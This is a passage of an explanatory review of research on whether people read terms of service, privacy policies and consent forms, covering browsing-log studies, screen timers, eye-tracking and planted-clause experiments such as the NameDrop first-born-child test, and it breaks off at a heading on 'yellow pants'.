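# Agreeing Without Reading: Evidence from Terms of Service and Consent Forms

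## Terms of service, consent forms and what counts as reading them

Organisations write terms of service, privacy policies, software licences and consent forms in advance, and other people accept them as they stand. Most people do not read them first. Lawyers, economists, computer scientists and medical researchers have studied this habit with different methods, and their results are hard to compare without knowing which document they used and what they counted as reading.

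### The documents and how people accept them

An end-user licence agreement (EULA) is the contract that sets the conditions for using a piece of software, usually shown in a window during installation. Terms of service, also called terms of use or terms and conditions, do the same for a website, an app or an online shop. Typical clauses limit the company's liability, allow it to change the terms on its own, send disputes to private arbitration and set where any lawsuit must take place. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of five AI companies as of November 2025. They note that companies revise their terms at irregular intervals and announce the changes by pop-up, by email or in a note on the policy itself. Someone who read the terms on joining may therefore not have read the current version.

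A privacy policy describes what an organisation does with personal data. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (Adhikari, Das and Dewri, 2025) lists the usual contents: what data the organisation collects and why, who else receives it, how long the organisation keeps it, and what choices the user has. Many sites state that anyone who visits has agreed to the policy, without asking for separate agreement.

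A consent form is the document a person signs to agree to take part in a study or receive a treatment. A researcher or clinician usually hands it over in person and can answer questions before the person signs, whereas shoppers on a website don't get that chance to ask.

The common form of acceptance online is the clickwrap, an agreement that a person accepts by clicking a button or ticking a box, with or without opening the text. American lawyers draw finer distinctions. In *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, Benoliel and Becher (2019) use "clickwrap" only for sites that present the entire terms before the user clicks "I agree". They use "sign-in-wrap" for sites that put a link beside the sign-up button and state that signing up means agreeing, and "browsewrap" for sites that put a link at the foot of the page and require no click. The broad sense of clickwrap is more useful for studying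 reading, because experimenters have used both full-text and link layouts, and the click leaves the same record in either.

American courts mostly treat that click as binding whether or not the person read the terms, a principle lawyers call the duty to read. In *Fteja v. Facebook* (2012), a man sued Facebook in New York, claiming that it had disabled his account because of his religion and ethnicity. Facebook's terms, which he denied having read, required users to bring all claims in Santa Clara County, California. The judge held that failing to read a contract does not release a person from it and, partly for that reason, transferred the case to California.

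His click was a sign-off, a recorded act of approval, such as a click, signature or vote, that others treat as agreement with the whole text. A machine-generated recommendation report is a document in which a language model sets out findings and proposals, often from many people's contributions, for a person or group to approve. The older evidence on terms of service and consent forms is relevant because the approver of such a report also signs off a long text they did not write, and can easily sign before reading it.

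### Opening, time, reading, understanding, accepting

Before accepting a document, a person may open it, keep it on the screen for a while, read it and understand it, but accepting requires none of these steps. Studies that report "readership" may have measured any of them.

Whether people open the terms is easiest to measure, because a web server logs each visit to the page. The share of people who open the text at all is the access rate. Time on text, how long the page or form is in front of the person, is almost as easy to record, but it is only an upper limit on reading time, because people may not read the whole time. Reading itself can't be logged, and eye-tracking comes closest to observing it. Otherwise, researchers infer it from time on text, self-reports, or whether people notice a planted clause, an odd or outrageous sentence added as a test. They measure understanding with a comprehension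 score, the share of questions about the text that a person answers correctly afterwards.

Nadia, an invented signer, joins a hiking app whose terms run to 4,000 words. She opens the link, but her phone rings, and the text stays open on her laptop for twenty minutes while she talks in the next room. She then reads the paragraph on refunds, about 120 words, and clicks "I agree". On a quiz afterwards, she gets three out of five questions right because she has used other apps and guesses well.

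Nadia read 3% of the terms. The access log lists her among the people who opened them, and the timer shows twenty minutes, more than an average reader needs for the whole text. Her comprehension score is 60%, mostly because of her experience with earlier apps. In a survey, she could truthfully say that she read at least part of the terms but not all of them. She would have missed a planted clause requiring users to wear a yellow hat on Sundays.

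People can also read a document without understanding it, or read and understand it without agreeing to it. Suppose Nadia reads every word of the consent form for a drug trial twice, but signs it believing that her doctor will pick the drug that suits her. She has missed the form's most important point, which is that a computer will assign the drug at random. Later she reads and understands a gym contract and decides not to sign it. A study that looks only at people who accepted would miss the one case in which reading changed what she did.

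### Expected reading time

To judge whether a given time on text could have been enough, researchers compare it with the expected reading time, the word count divided by a normal adult reading speed. For Nadia's terms:

4,000 words ÷ 238 words a minute ≈ 16.8 minutes, or about 17 minutes.

The figure of 238 words a minute comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024), which pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants to estimate how fast adults silently read English non-fiction. Psychologists had long quoted 300 words a minute, which Brysbaert judges too high. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the 4,000 words would take them 13 to 23 minutes. Older adults and people reading in a second language are slower.

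The estimate is more likely to be too short than too long for contracts. In two older speed tests that used college-level paragraphs, students averaged between 130 and 212 words a minute, though some of their time went to marking a misfit word in each paragraph. At 130 words a minute, Nadia would need half an hour to read her terms.

The calculation is most useful for showing that someone has not read a document. Brysbaert cites a review of speed reading which concluded that nobody exceeds 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding. By that limit, a person who spends less than four minutes on 4,000 words has not read them all in any useful sense. At normal speed, a person reads about 160 words in forty seconds. Spending a long time on a document is much weaker evidence of having read it, as Nadia's phone call shows.

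### How long the documents are

The best long-run figures are for privacy policies, because the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps old copies of web pages. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, collected 56,416 distinct policy texts from 1996 to 2021, mostly from popular sites. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) used a million documents, including some from many smaller sites. The reading times below are calculated at 238 words per minute.

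| Source and measure | Date | Words | Expected reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner, mean | 2000 | 1,146 | 5 minutes |
| Wagner, mean | March 2011 | 2,159 | 9 minutes |
| Wagner, mean | March 2021 | 4,191 | 18 minutes |
| *Privacy Policies over Time*, median | early 2009 | 876 | 4 minutes |
| *Privacy Policies over Time*, median | late 2019 | 1,522 | 6 minutes |

The two sets of figures differ by more than a factor of two in recent years, and both are probably accurate for the policies they cover. A few very long documents raise a mean but barely change a median, and popular sites have longer policies: *Privacy Policies over Time* gives 3,303 words for the thousand most visited sites in 2018. Lengths also vary widely, from 248 words at the 5th percentile to 3,404 at the 95th. A "typical" policy may therefore take six minutes to read or eighteen, depending on whether one picks sites at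 random or the ones people use most. Microsoft's policy, the longest in Wagner's collection, would take 152 minutes at the slightly faster 250 words a minute she assumed.

Both series rise, partly because of laws meant to inform people better. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Wagner found that between March and June of that year, policies that mention the GDPR grew by 928 words on average, compared with 159 for those that do not. When California's privacy act came into force in 2020, policies that mention it grew by 1,104 words. Wagner suggests that companies had new matters to cover and also copied the regulations' legal language.

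### How hard they are

The usual yardstick of difficulty is a readability grade, an estimate, from sentence and word length, of the years of US schooling a reader needs to follow a text. The most common version is the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text that averages 25 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores 14.2 on the Flesch-Kincaid grade scale, the level of a second-year university student. Flesch Reading Ease uses the same two averages but scores text from 0 (hardest) to 100 (easiest), with 60 as the usual threshold for plain English.

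Benoliel and Becher applied the Flesch Reading Ease and Flesch-Kincaid formulas to the sign-in-wrap contracts of 500 of the most visited websites in the United States, using data from September 2018. The mean grade level was 14.67, and 498 of the 500 contracts were harder than grade 8, the level commonly advised for consumer texts. The median Reading Ease score was 34.2, about the level of academic journal articles. The average sentence was longer than 25 words in 70.4% of the contracts, and one game company's terms contained a sentence of 161 words. The contracts of more popular sites were little or no clearer than those of less popular ones.

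Other samples are similarly hard to read. *Why a New Deal Must Address the Readability of U.S. Consumer Contracts* reports that the standard terms of the largest American retailers, digital and software companies, banks and credit-card issuers are written at college level, at least six grades above the average American adult's reading level. In *Privacy Policies over Time*, the median grade level of privacy policies rose from 11.9 to 13.2 by 2019.

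It is less clear whether the GDPR, which demands "clear and plain language", made policies easier to read. Benoliel and Becher also studied more than 200 policies on popular British and Irish sites and found a small improvement. Becher reports in *Consumers Can’t Understand the Online Contracts They “Agree” To. Now What?* that the average grade fell from 13.62 before the regulation to 12.36 after it. Wagner's larger collection became slightly harder to read between March 2018 and June 2020, by about two months of schooling. The two studies used different samples and formulas, but in both the texts remained well above grade 8.

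Benoliel and Becher cite advice from the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health to write consent forms at an eighth-grade level or below, the same standard that nearly all the online contracts missed.

The 500-contract study graded the texts without testing any readers. The Flesch–Kincaid formula was developed from tests of US Navy personnel on Navy technical passages, and it depends only on the length of words and sentences. Splitting every sentence in the example above in half lowers the grade from 14.2 to 9.3, even if the content stays just as obscure. Different formulas also give different grades to the same text. The median policy of 2021 requires 13.4 years of education by one of Wagner's measures and 16.7 by another, largely because the designers of the measures assumed different levels of comprehension.

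Readability formulas also do not measure vagueness. Wagner found that 72% of sentences in policies from 2021 contained at least one vague word, such as "significant" or "mainly", that obscures what the company is committing to. When three legal experts labelled the data practices in each of 115 privacy policies, their agreement ranged from 0.91 to 0.49 depending on the topic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On some topics, then, a comprehension test for ordinary readers would have no undisputed correct answers.

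### Why estimates of readership run from under 1% to about 65%

The European Commission's *Study on consumers' attitudes towards online Terms and Conditions (T&Cs)* (2016) reviewed earlier research and found estimates of readership from less than 1% to about 65%, depending on the situation and the method. The upper figure counts people who read the terms "at least partially". The lowest figures come from logs of ordinary browsing, which count how many shoppers open the licence page. Higher figures tend to come from surveys in which people describe their own habits. Someone who once glanced at a first paragraph can truthfully claim to have read the terms in part, so the same person could count as a reader or a non-reader depending on the question.

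The Commission's own experiments, with 1,000 people in each of 12 countries, found nearly the same range of reading rates within a single project. Participants went through the steps of ordering from an online shop, and between 90 and 95% accepted the terms. When the terms were behind an optional link, 9.4% opened them. When participants had to scroll through the text to continue, 77.9% said afterwards that they had at least scanned it, but only 10.5% of those given the standard long version said they had read all of it.

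The same Commission study can be cited for a readership of online terms of 9.4%, 10.5% or 77.9%. When the terms were behind a link, 90.6% of participants never opened it. When participants were made to scroll through the text, 22.1% admitted to reading none of it. The Commission compares these last two figures and recommends showing the text by default. But the computer recorded the 90.6%, while participants reported the 22.1% themselves, so the gap reflects a change in measure as well as a change in layout. The Commission concedes that only an experiment with the same outcome measure in both layouts could show how much readership improves.

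Adhikari and colleagues cite a different 65% figure, the share of online consumers who decide not to register at a website because they find its privacy policy incomprehensible. This is hard to reconcile with an acceptance rate above 90% in the Commission's shops, unless people are reporting something they did once rather than what they usually do.

The choice of measure also matters for an old argument in law and economics. Some scholars defend unread contracts on the theory that an informed minority of readers protects everyone else by rejecting bad terms, since a company that cannot tell readers from non-readers has to write acceptable terms for both. Such a minority could exist if 9.4% of shoppers open the text, but probably does not if most of them glance at the first screen and go back to their order. An access rate alone does not show how much they read.

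## Measured reading: logs, timers, observers and eye-tracking

The browsing records used to calculate an access rate usually also show how long people kept the text open. Researchers have gathered such records from software shops, installation screens and consent dialogs. Staff can time how long people spend on paper forms, and an eye-tracker can show where on the page a person looked.

### Software shoppers who could open the licence

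*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) tested whether an informed minority exists. It studied software companies' sites, a good place to look for readers because the licence decides what a buyer may do with the product and a rival's terms are a few clicks away. A research company supplied the browsing records of 92,411 American households for January 2007. It had recruited the households by dialling random telephone numbers, and they had agreed to install a program that logged the address of every web page they visited and the time they spent on it.

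In their 2014 article, Bakos and colleagues followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. One or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read no more than a small portion of it. The details that follow come from the 2009 working paper, which covers fewer visitors (45,091) and companies (66) but gives the method and counts in full.

To find licence pages, the researchers went through each company's site, searched it, and checked the browsing records for addresses containing words such as "EULA", "legal" or "terms". They found 240 pages at 56 retailers and 34 more at 10 companies that give software away. Anyone who spent at least one second on one of these pages counted as having opened the licence. The researchers left out companies that make buyers accept the licence during checkout, so every opening they counted was voluntary.

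Identifying shoppers was harder, because people also visit a software company's site to find a manual, get help with a fault or watch its advertisements, and these visitors have no reason to read a licence. The researchers therefore used three definitions of a shopper, ranging from anyone who viewed two pages to people who began to pay. They counted visits both by session, which ended after 30 minutes without activity, and by month, which combined all of one person's visits to the same company because people often come back several times before buying.

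| Retail visitors counted as shoppers | Single sessions | Opened the licence | Visits joined by month | Opened the licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed at least 2 pages | 120,545 | 55 (0.05%) | 63,272 | 53 (0.08%) |
| Viewed at least 5 pages | 67,769 | 50 (0.07%) | 40,697 | 49 (0.12%) |
| Began to pay | 5,509 | 5 (0.09%) | 3,534 | 6 (0.17%) |

Counting by month gives six openings among people who began to pay, one more than counting by session, probably because someone opened the terms on one day and went to the checkout on another. Visitors to the free-software companies opened licences more often, in 0.14% of sessions and in up to 0.63% of monthly visits. The researchers suggest that some people suspect a catch in anything free.

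Most of these "shoppers" may never have intended to buy, which would make the reading rate look lower than it is among real customers. Of the 49 monthly visitors who viewed at least five pages and opened a licence, 6 began to pay and 43 did not. To work out how much the casual visitors could matter, Bakos and colleagues assume that all 43 were serious shoppers, and that the only serious shoppers among the non-readers were the 3,528 who began to pay. Even under these assumptions, which strongly favour a high reading rate, readers would make up only 49 of 3,577 serious shoppers, or 1.37%.

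The few people who opened a retail licence spent a median of 29 seconds on it and a mean of 47.7 seconds. The retailers' licences averaged 2,277 words, which would take about 9.6 minutes to read. In 29 seconds an average reader gets through about 115 words, or 5% of the text. With 55 openings, a mean of 47.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 45.4, nobody can have stayed longer than about six and a half minutes, because one longer stay would have pushed the standard deviation above the reported value. So none of the 55 had time to read a licence of average length at normal speed, though someone could have finished a short one.

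Shoppers might also learn about bad terms from other people without opening the contract. To check, the researchers listed 25 popular sites that might discuss licences, such as consumer magazines and technology news sites, and looked through the pages their shoppers had viewed there. In 148,552 sessions, they found three people who had looked at anything about licence terms. Two had downloaded a program that scans licences for worrying clauses, and the third had followed a reference to a mock licence.

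Visitors opened licences more often on the sites of companies with low revenue, which fits the idea that people trust big names, but also on the sites of publicly listed companies, which doesn't fit that idea. Older and richer visitors opened licences slightly more often, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. Together, these factors changed the rate very little.

The panel members knew that a program was logging their browsing. The research company tried to keep the tracking unobtrusive, and if it made people self-conscious, it should have raised the rate of reading. A bigger worry is that the data come from January 2007, before most people shopped on phones. The study also covers only one kind of product.

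### Buyers who had to click "I agree"

In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011), Marotta-Wurgler used the same January 2007 records to test whether shoppers had failed to notice the link. She kept the 56 retailers with optional licences and added 25 that made buyers click "I agree" before they could pay. Of those 25, 22 put the licence behind a link beside the button and three displayed the text in a scroll box.

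At the 22 companies with a link, customers began to pay in 381 sessions. All of them had to confirm that they agreed to a licence, and two opened it. When each customer's sessions within a month are combined, 3 of 205 customers opened it, or 1.46%, the highest rate in the study. The estimate is rough because the sample is so small, and Marotta-Wurgler gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3%.

Her tables report the mean, median and standard deviation of the time these three customers spent on the licence, which imply individual times of about 58, 106 and 686 seconds. Only the third customer, who spent more than eleven minutes, had time to read 2,300 words at an ordinary speed. So among 205 people who formally agreed to a contract, at most one is likely to have read all of it beforehand, and that customer may have been on the phone during that time, as Nadia was.

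Marotta-Wurgler found that companies requiring a click had an access rate 0.36 percentage points higher on average than those that did not, or one more opened licence for every 278 shoppers. After she adjusted for differences between the companies, products and shoppers, requiring a click was associated with slightly fewer openings under her two broader definitions of a shopper, and the 0.7-point gain among people who began to pay was not statistically significant. Companies chose their own layouts, so this was not an experiment. But a required click would need a far larger effect than this to get buyers to read the terms.

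The three companies with scroll boxes show how an access rate can mislead in the opposite direction. Everyone who began to pay there had the licence on the screen, so the log counts 523 visits as having "opened" it. The median time on that page was 65 seconds and the mean 117. But customers also had to type their name, billing address and card details there, which must have taken much of the 65 seconds. The log doesn't show how much time was left for the licence.

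Both papers use the same browsing records, so they don't confirm each other independently. For the same 120,545 visits to retailers with optional licences, the 2009 paper reports 55 openings (0.05%) and the 2011 paper reports 40 (0.03%), but the difference doesn't affect any conclusion. Marotta-Wurgler points out that the records cannot show whether someone saved or printed a licence to read later. Such a person would look like someone who left after a few seconds. The access rate would still include them, so they could number at most one or two in every 1,000 shoppers.

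### Timers on installation screens and consent dialogs

Many people first see a software licence when they install the program, often after paying for it. The installer shows everyone the text in a window and waits for an answer, so only the time they spend on that screen can indicate whether they read it.

In *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, Sauro, a usability researcher, examines the installation logs of about 2,500 users of several consumer programs from one large, unnamed software company. The median time on the licence screen was 6 seconds, long enough for an average reader to take in about 24 words. He calculates with 95% confidence that at least 70% of users spent less than 12 seconds there.

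Sauro also assumes that reading the whole licence takes at least two minutes and finds, again with 95% confidence, that no more than 8% of users stayed that long. The share who read it all is probably lower, because two minutes at 238 words a minute covers only 476 words, about a fifth of the average retail licence in Bakos and colleagues' sample. These users had also agreed to give the company feedback on its software, which probably makes them more attentive than most.

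Timers measure how fast people accept but not why. To look for a reason, Böhme and Köpsell showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool in *Trained to accept?* (2010), which used a 2 × 2 × 3 design. Asking politely and using button texts that made clear that the decision was voluntary both reduced the share of people who consented.

This was a surprise, because studies in social psychology usually find that polite requests make people more willing to agree. Böhme and Köpsell think politeness did have a small positive effect, but that a stronger habit outweighed it. People see so many licence screens that give them no real choice that they have learned to accept anything that looks like one. Polite or voluntary wording made the dialog look less like a licence, so fewer people accepted it by reflex.

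Sauro quotes a timing from the same experiment, in which more than half of the users took less than 8 seconds, too little to read the whole notice. That is close to the median he found among a different company's users on a different kind of screen. The users in the experiment had installed a privacy tool, so one might have expected them to read a consent request more carefully than most people.

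The experiment is good evidence that the wording changed how many people agreed, but it is less certain that habit explains the change. Users may instead read the few words on a button that stresses choice, learn that they can refuse, and do so. Both explanations fit the result, and in both, users leave most of the notice unread.

Cookie notices are now a much more common consent screen than software licences. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) describes three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to interact with a notice at the bottom of the screen, especially on the left. They were also more willing to accept tracking when the notice offered two options than when they had to give permission in more detail. Design had large effects on clicking, but the logs didn't record whether visitors read the notices. A visitor may click on a notice just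 to get it out of the way, so more clicks after a redesign don't show that more people know what they agreed to.

### A paper form with someone keeping time

Paper consent forms leave no log. Someone has to sit nearby and time the reader, who then knows that somebody is waiting.

In *Interactive Informed Consent* (2013), Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues gave 90 people the full consent form for a real study of nerve damage from chemotherapy. The participants were research professionals at a San Francisco medical centre and patients who had just finished an unrelated appointment there. Half received the form on paper, and half received it on a tablet with an introductory video and a quiz. A coordinator recorded how many minutes each person in the paper group spent on the form before feeling ready to sign or refuse.

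People with the paper form took 13.2 minutes on average, with a range of 4 to 21.5 minutes. At 238 words a minute, 13.2 minutes is enough to read about 3,100 words, so many of them may well have read the whole form. Even the fastest spent forty times as long as the median user spent on Sauro's licence screen.

The 13-minute reading time is not a reliable guide to how long people normally spend on a consent form, because most of the study's conditions favoured careful reading. The coordinators encouraged participants to review the form fully. The information letter told them that the study would test their understanding and recall, and they were to receive a $27 gift card after completing an online questionnaire the next day. Nobody had a real decision to make, because the form was for a study of cancer patients, and patients with cancer could not take part. The participants were also unusually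 well educated, and 73% of the patients had a college or advanced degree. A person signing a form before an actual treatment may be frightened or in pain, and has no test to prepare for. Participants spent a long time on the form under these conditions, but the study cannot separate the effects of encouragement, payment, the announced test and observation.

The time spent reading did not lead to much understanding either. On the twelve questions asked the next day, the patients who had used the paper form got 58% right and the research professionals 57%. Of the patients, 86% knew that they could leave the study at any point. But only 48% knew the risks of its main procedure, a test of how the skin responds to heat and cold, and 14% knew whom to call with questions about their rights. None of the research professionals in the paper group could correctly say what a participant has to do during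 that test.

Rowbotham and colleagues found no significant correlation between the time a person spent on the form and their comprehension score. Only 69 people completed the questionnaire, so the study could have missed a weak correlation. Some people may also have taken longer because they found the text difficult, which would hide any benefit of extra time.

### Where the eyes go and where they stop

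Eye-tracking can show whether a person looked at a text or only had it on the screen. Eyes move across a page in jumps, with short pauses called fixations. A camera below the monitor can record where each fixation lands. Dwell time is the total time a person's gaze rests on an area. Steinfeld used eye-tracking to study whether people are more willing to read a privacy policy when it is shown by default, but did not compare different layouts.

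Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026) compared three layouts of a privacy policy in *Designing for Understanding*. They combined the policies of TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat into one text of about 2,000 words. They told 48 participants, mostly students around 20 years old, that they were testing a new social media interface. After a mock sign-up, each person saw one layout. "Plain" was continuous text with bold headings, "Tab" hid each section behind its title, and "Highlight" added a one-sentence summary to each hidden section.

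Average dwell time was 8.0 seconds for Plain, 6.2 for Highlight and 5.9 for Tab, against an expected reading time of 8.4 minutes. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether these times cover the whole policy or one of its nine sections, but their statistics suggest one section. They report a correlation of −0.10 (p = 0.043) between average fixation length and correct answers. A correlation that weak would be far from significant with 48 observations, one per person, but it would be significant with around 400, and 48 people times nine sections makes 432.

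If so, a participant with the Plain layout looked at the policy for about 72 seconds in total, long enough to read roughly 285 of its 2,000 words. If the 8 seconds cover the whole text, the participant had time to read about 32 words. Either way, the average participant left most of the policy unread. The standard deviation for Plain was 16.3 seconds, twice the mean, so a few participants read with some care while many hardly looked.

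The recordings also show the order in which people looked. With the Plain layout, they generally started at the top and worked down, and their attention often faded in the later sections. With Tab, they jumped around and skipped many sections. With Highlight, they skipped fewer and followed a more orderly path. In a long scrolling text, therefore, fewer people read a clause near the end than one near the beginning. When a layout hides the text behind titles, whether anyone sees a clause depends on its title.

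The ranking of the three layouts by dwell time is less certain. Tab had the lowest average, yet Xiao and colleagues report that Highlight had significantly shorter times than both other layouts. A rank-based test can disagree with the averages when a few values are very large, but with 15 to 17 people in each group it would be unwise to rely on the difference. If the analysis did treat each section as a separate observation, it also counted the same person up to nine times, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

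Participants answered 63% of the questions about the policy correctly, and the layout made no significant difference. Accuracy varied widely by topic, with 87.5% answering correctly about personalised advertising and 27.1% about two-factor authentication, a login that asks for a second proof of identity. Young social media users probably knew about the advertising already. Participants who looked at the policy for longer tended to answer more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.33), but Rowbotham and colleagues found no such link for their consent form. Eye-tracking counts only the time someone spends looking at the words, whereas a coordinator's timing also includes time spent looking away.

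The laboratory also distorts reading behaviour. These students sat in front of an eye-tracker calibrated to their gaze and received course credit for attending. They did not know that the study was about the privacy policy, which probably kept their behaviour closer to normal than that of people who expected a test. Even so, they had set aside the time and were not waiting to use a service, so a person signing up at home may look for even less time.

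Afterwards the researchers asked everyone how carefully they had read. The answers averaged about 5 on a 10-point scale for all three layouts, although the recorded attention differed between them. People seem to have only a loose idea of how much of a text they have looked at, which matters for any study that relies on self-reports, as the European Commission's partly did.

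## Tests with planted clauses

Planted clauses are a more direct test than timers of whether people took in the words. Researchers add an odd sentence to a document and let people accept the document as usual. They may then count the people who refuse to sign, who mention the sentence in their comments, or who remember it afterwards. These counts can differ widely for the same group, so the meaning of a claim that people "missed" a clause depends on which count it uses.

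### A first-born child as payment

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 undergraduates to join it. The students, from a large communication class at a university in the eastern United States, believed that their university was working with NameDrop and that they were helping to evaluate the site before its launch. The researchers adapted NameDrop's privacy policy and terms of service from LinkedIn's. The privacy policy was 7,977 words long and the terms of service 4,316, according to Naked Security's *Users sign away their firstborns on fake social network*.

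Students could agree to the privacy policy through a "quick join" option without opening it, and 74% did. The other 144 kept it open for 73 seconds on average. Nobody could skip the terms, but students left that page after an average of 51 seconds. The policy would take about 30 minutes to read and the terms about 16 at the 250 to 280 words a minute that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch assumed, or 34 and 18 minutes at 238 words a minute. A few long stays raised the averages. The median time on the terms was 14 seconds, enough to read about 56 words at the slower speed.

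The researchers added two clauses to the terms. One allowed NameDrop to share all its data with third parties, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), and warned that this could affect a user's chances of getting a job, a loan or a university place. The other required users to hand over their first-born child as the company's property, and it applied until 2050 to users who had no children yet. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% of the students missed these clauses. The quick-join option can't explain this result, because the terms appeared on every student's screen.

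### How the researchers counted a miss

The 98% figure depends on what students chose to write. Consumerist's *Study* (2016) reports that, after signing up, students answered open-ended questions about any concerns they had with the policies. UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox* reports that nine students mentioned the child clause and 11 raised concerns about data sharing. That is 1.7% and 2.0% of the 543 students. Everyone else counts as having missed the clauses, including any student who read the child clause, took it as a joke and didn't mention it.

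The count can also overstate how many students read the terms. Only one student named the NSA, and anyone can worry about data sharing on a social network without reading its terms.

Accounts of the study differ on how many students accepted. In *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, a consumer law blog post about an early version of the study, law professor Jeff Sovern wrote that every student signed up, including the nine who had objected to the child clause. MediaPost's *Web Users Agree To Anything Online, Study Finds* also reported that all of them ticked the box. But the abstract of the journal article gives 97% for the privacy policy and 93% for the terms. These figures are safer to cite because they come from the researchers themselves and from the later version.

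If 93% accepted, about 38 students refused the terms. Only nine mentioned the child clause, so roughly 30 of the refusers had another reason or gave none. The refusers spent about 90 seconds longer on the terms than the students who agreed, so some may have read something they disliked and never mentioned it.

### A kidney as payment

*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports a similar test, run in June 2017 on 500 Americans aged 50 and over from a paid survey panel. Older people report more concern about privacy than younger people do and more often claim to read policies, so they might have been expected to do better. After feedback that the child clause did not suit this age group, the researchers replaced it with one that required users to give NameDrop a kidney, which surgeons would remove within six months at the user's expense. Anyone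 without a spare kidney would owe a hand, an eyeball or another body part. The clause's title included the words "organ-assignment clause", so even someone who only skimmed the headings could have caught it.

The researchers put two more clauses in the privacy policy. One let NameDrop turn on a user's camera or microphone at any time without further notice, and the other was a version of the NSA clause.

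| | Students | Adults aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 543 | 500 |
| Agreed to the privacy policy without opening it | 74% | 77.6% |
| Median time on the terms | 14 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83.4% |
| Mentioned the child or organ clause | 9 (1.7%) | 4 (0.8%) |

The older group spent longer on the terms, but 32 seconds is only enough time to read about 125 of the 4,741 words. Participants said in the survey that they had spent about 12 or 13 minutes reading the terms of real social networks when they joined, but they spent an average of 81 seconds on NameDrop's.

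Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch conclude that the 496 people who did not mention the organ clause probably did not notice it. But 83 people refused the terms, and if all of them did so because of the clause, about 17% of the group noticed it. That is unlikely, because people who refused spent no longer on the terms than people who accepted (p = 0.78). Times ranged from 6 seconds to almost 21 minutes, though, so the test could have missed a modest difference. People also had other reasons to refuse, since NameDrop looked like a rival to LinkedIn and the researchers concede that a site about jobs may not have interested this age group.

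The camera clause shows why any count of people who missed a clause should be reported with the share who opened the document. Only one of the 500 participants mentioned the clause, but 388 had agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, so they couldn't have seen it. Of the 112 who opened the policy, 43 (38%) refused it. People who open a policy are probably warier to begin with, so this doesn't show that opening one makes people refuse.

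Both groups knew they were taking part in a university study, and Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch suggest that trust in the university may have made people more willing to accept. The older participants had also been told they could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had little at stake. Both factors would make people more careless than at a real sign-up, but the layout probably made them more likely to read. The older group chose between two buttons of the same kind, one to sign up and one to read the privacy policy, and 22.4% chose to read, a far larger share than among the software shoppers whom Bakos and colleagues tracked.

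### Publicity stunts

Companies have planted clauses in terms shown to the public. In 2014, security researchers backed by Europol, the European Union's police agency, set up a free Wi-Fi hotspot in London. Its terms required users to give up their first-born child "for the duration of eternity". Six people signed up, according to a Guardian report excerpted on PogoWasRight, a privacy news site. Consumerist reports that a British retailer got customers to sign away their immortal souls in 2010.

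Six signers are too few to support Consumerist's claim that the Wi-Fi test had the same result as the NameDrop study. The count doesn't show how many people saw the terms and turned away, and a few of the six may have read the clause and found it funny. These tests are best treated as case reports, since they show that some people will accept such a clause but not how common that is.

The stunts also had no control group of people who saw the same terms without the odd clause, and neither did the test with older adults. All 500 participants in that test saw the organ clause, so there is no way to tell how many of the 83 refusals it caused. If 16% of a control group had refused the ordinary terms, the clause would have made almost no difference.

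### Reasons to notice and say nothing

A person may read an outrageous clause and take it for a joke. In the comments on Slashdot's *TOS Agreements Require Giving Up First Born*, which reported the NameDrop story, one reader said that he would have laughed and clicked "accept", and that a plausible but ominous clause might have led more people to refuse. Others pointed out that no court would enforce the sale of a child. A commenter who identified himself as a lawyer said that he reviews such terms for clients but doesn't read them when he signs up for services himself. The commenters were anonymous and weren't in the study, but they gave sensible reasons for a reader to stay silent.

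The more absurd a planted clause is, the more certain it is that a reader would notice it, but the easier it is to dismiss. The NSA clause had the opposite problem because it sounds like part of an ordinary privacy policy. It stated that NameDrop "may be required" to share data with government agencies, and someone could read that closely without finding anything to remark on.

The effect of silence on the results can be put as a simple product:

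share who mention the clause = share who notice it × share of noticers who mention it

Of the students, 1.7% mentioned the child clause. If everyone who noticed it mentioned it, 1.7% noticed. If one in four did, 6.6% noticed, and if one in ten did, about 17%. The answers to open-ended questions aren't enough to tell which is right, but the reading times help. IBTimes UK reports that 87% of the students spent less than a minute on the terms, and a minute is long enough to read about 6% of the text. If the roughly 70 students who stayed longer all noticed the clause and nobody else did, about one in eight of them mentioned it, and 87% of the students missed it rather than 98%. For the miss rate to be much lower than 87%, many students would have had to spot the clause while scrolling past it in a few seconds.

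The NameDrop results are good evidence that most people did not read the terms, but weaker evidence that exactly 98% missed the clause. A fairer test would show the clause on its own to a separate group and ask the same open question about concerns. The share who mentioned it would give an estimate of what proportion of people who notice the clause mention it.

Silence matters less for the informed minority theory, which depends on people refusing to sign up. On Sovern's account, the nine students who objected to the child clause signed up anyway. If that is right, NameDrop would have lost no users by including the clause, even though a few people had read it. It is unclear from the journal figures whether he is right, because some of the nine may have been among the students who refused.

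### Yellow pants

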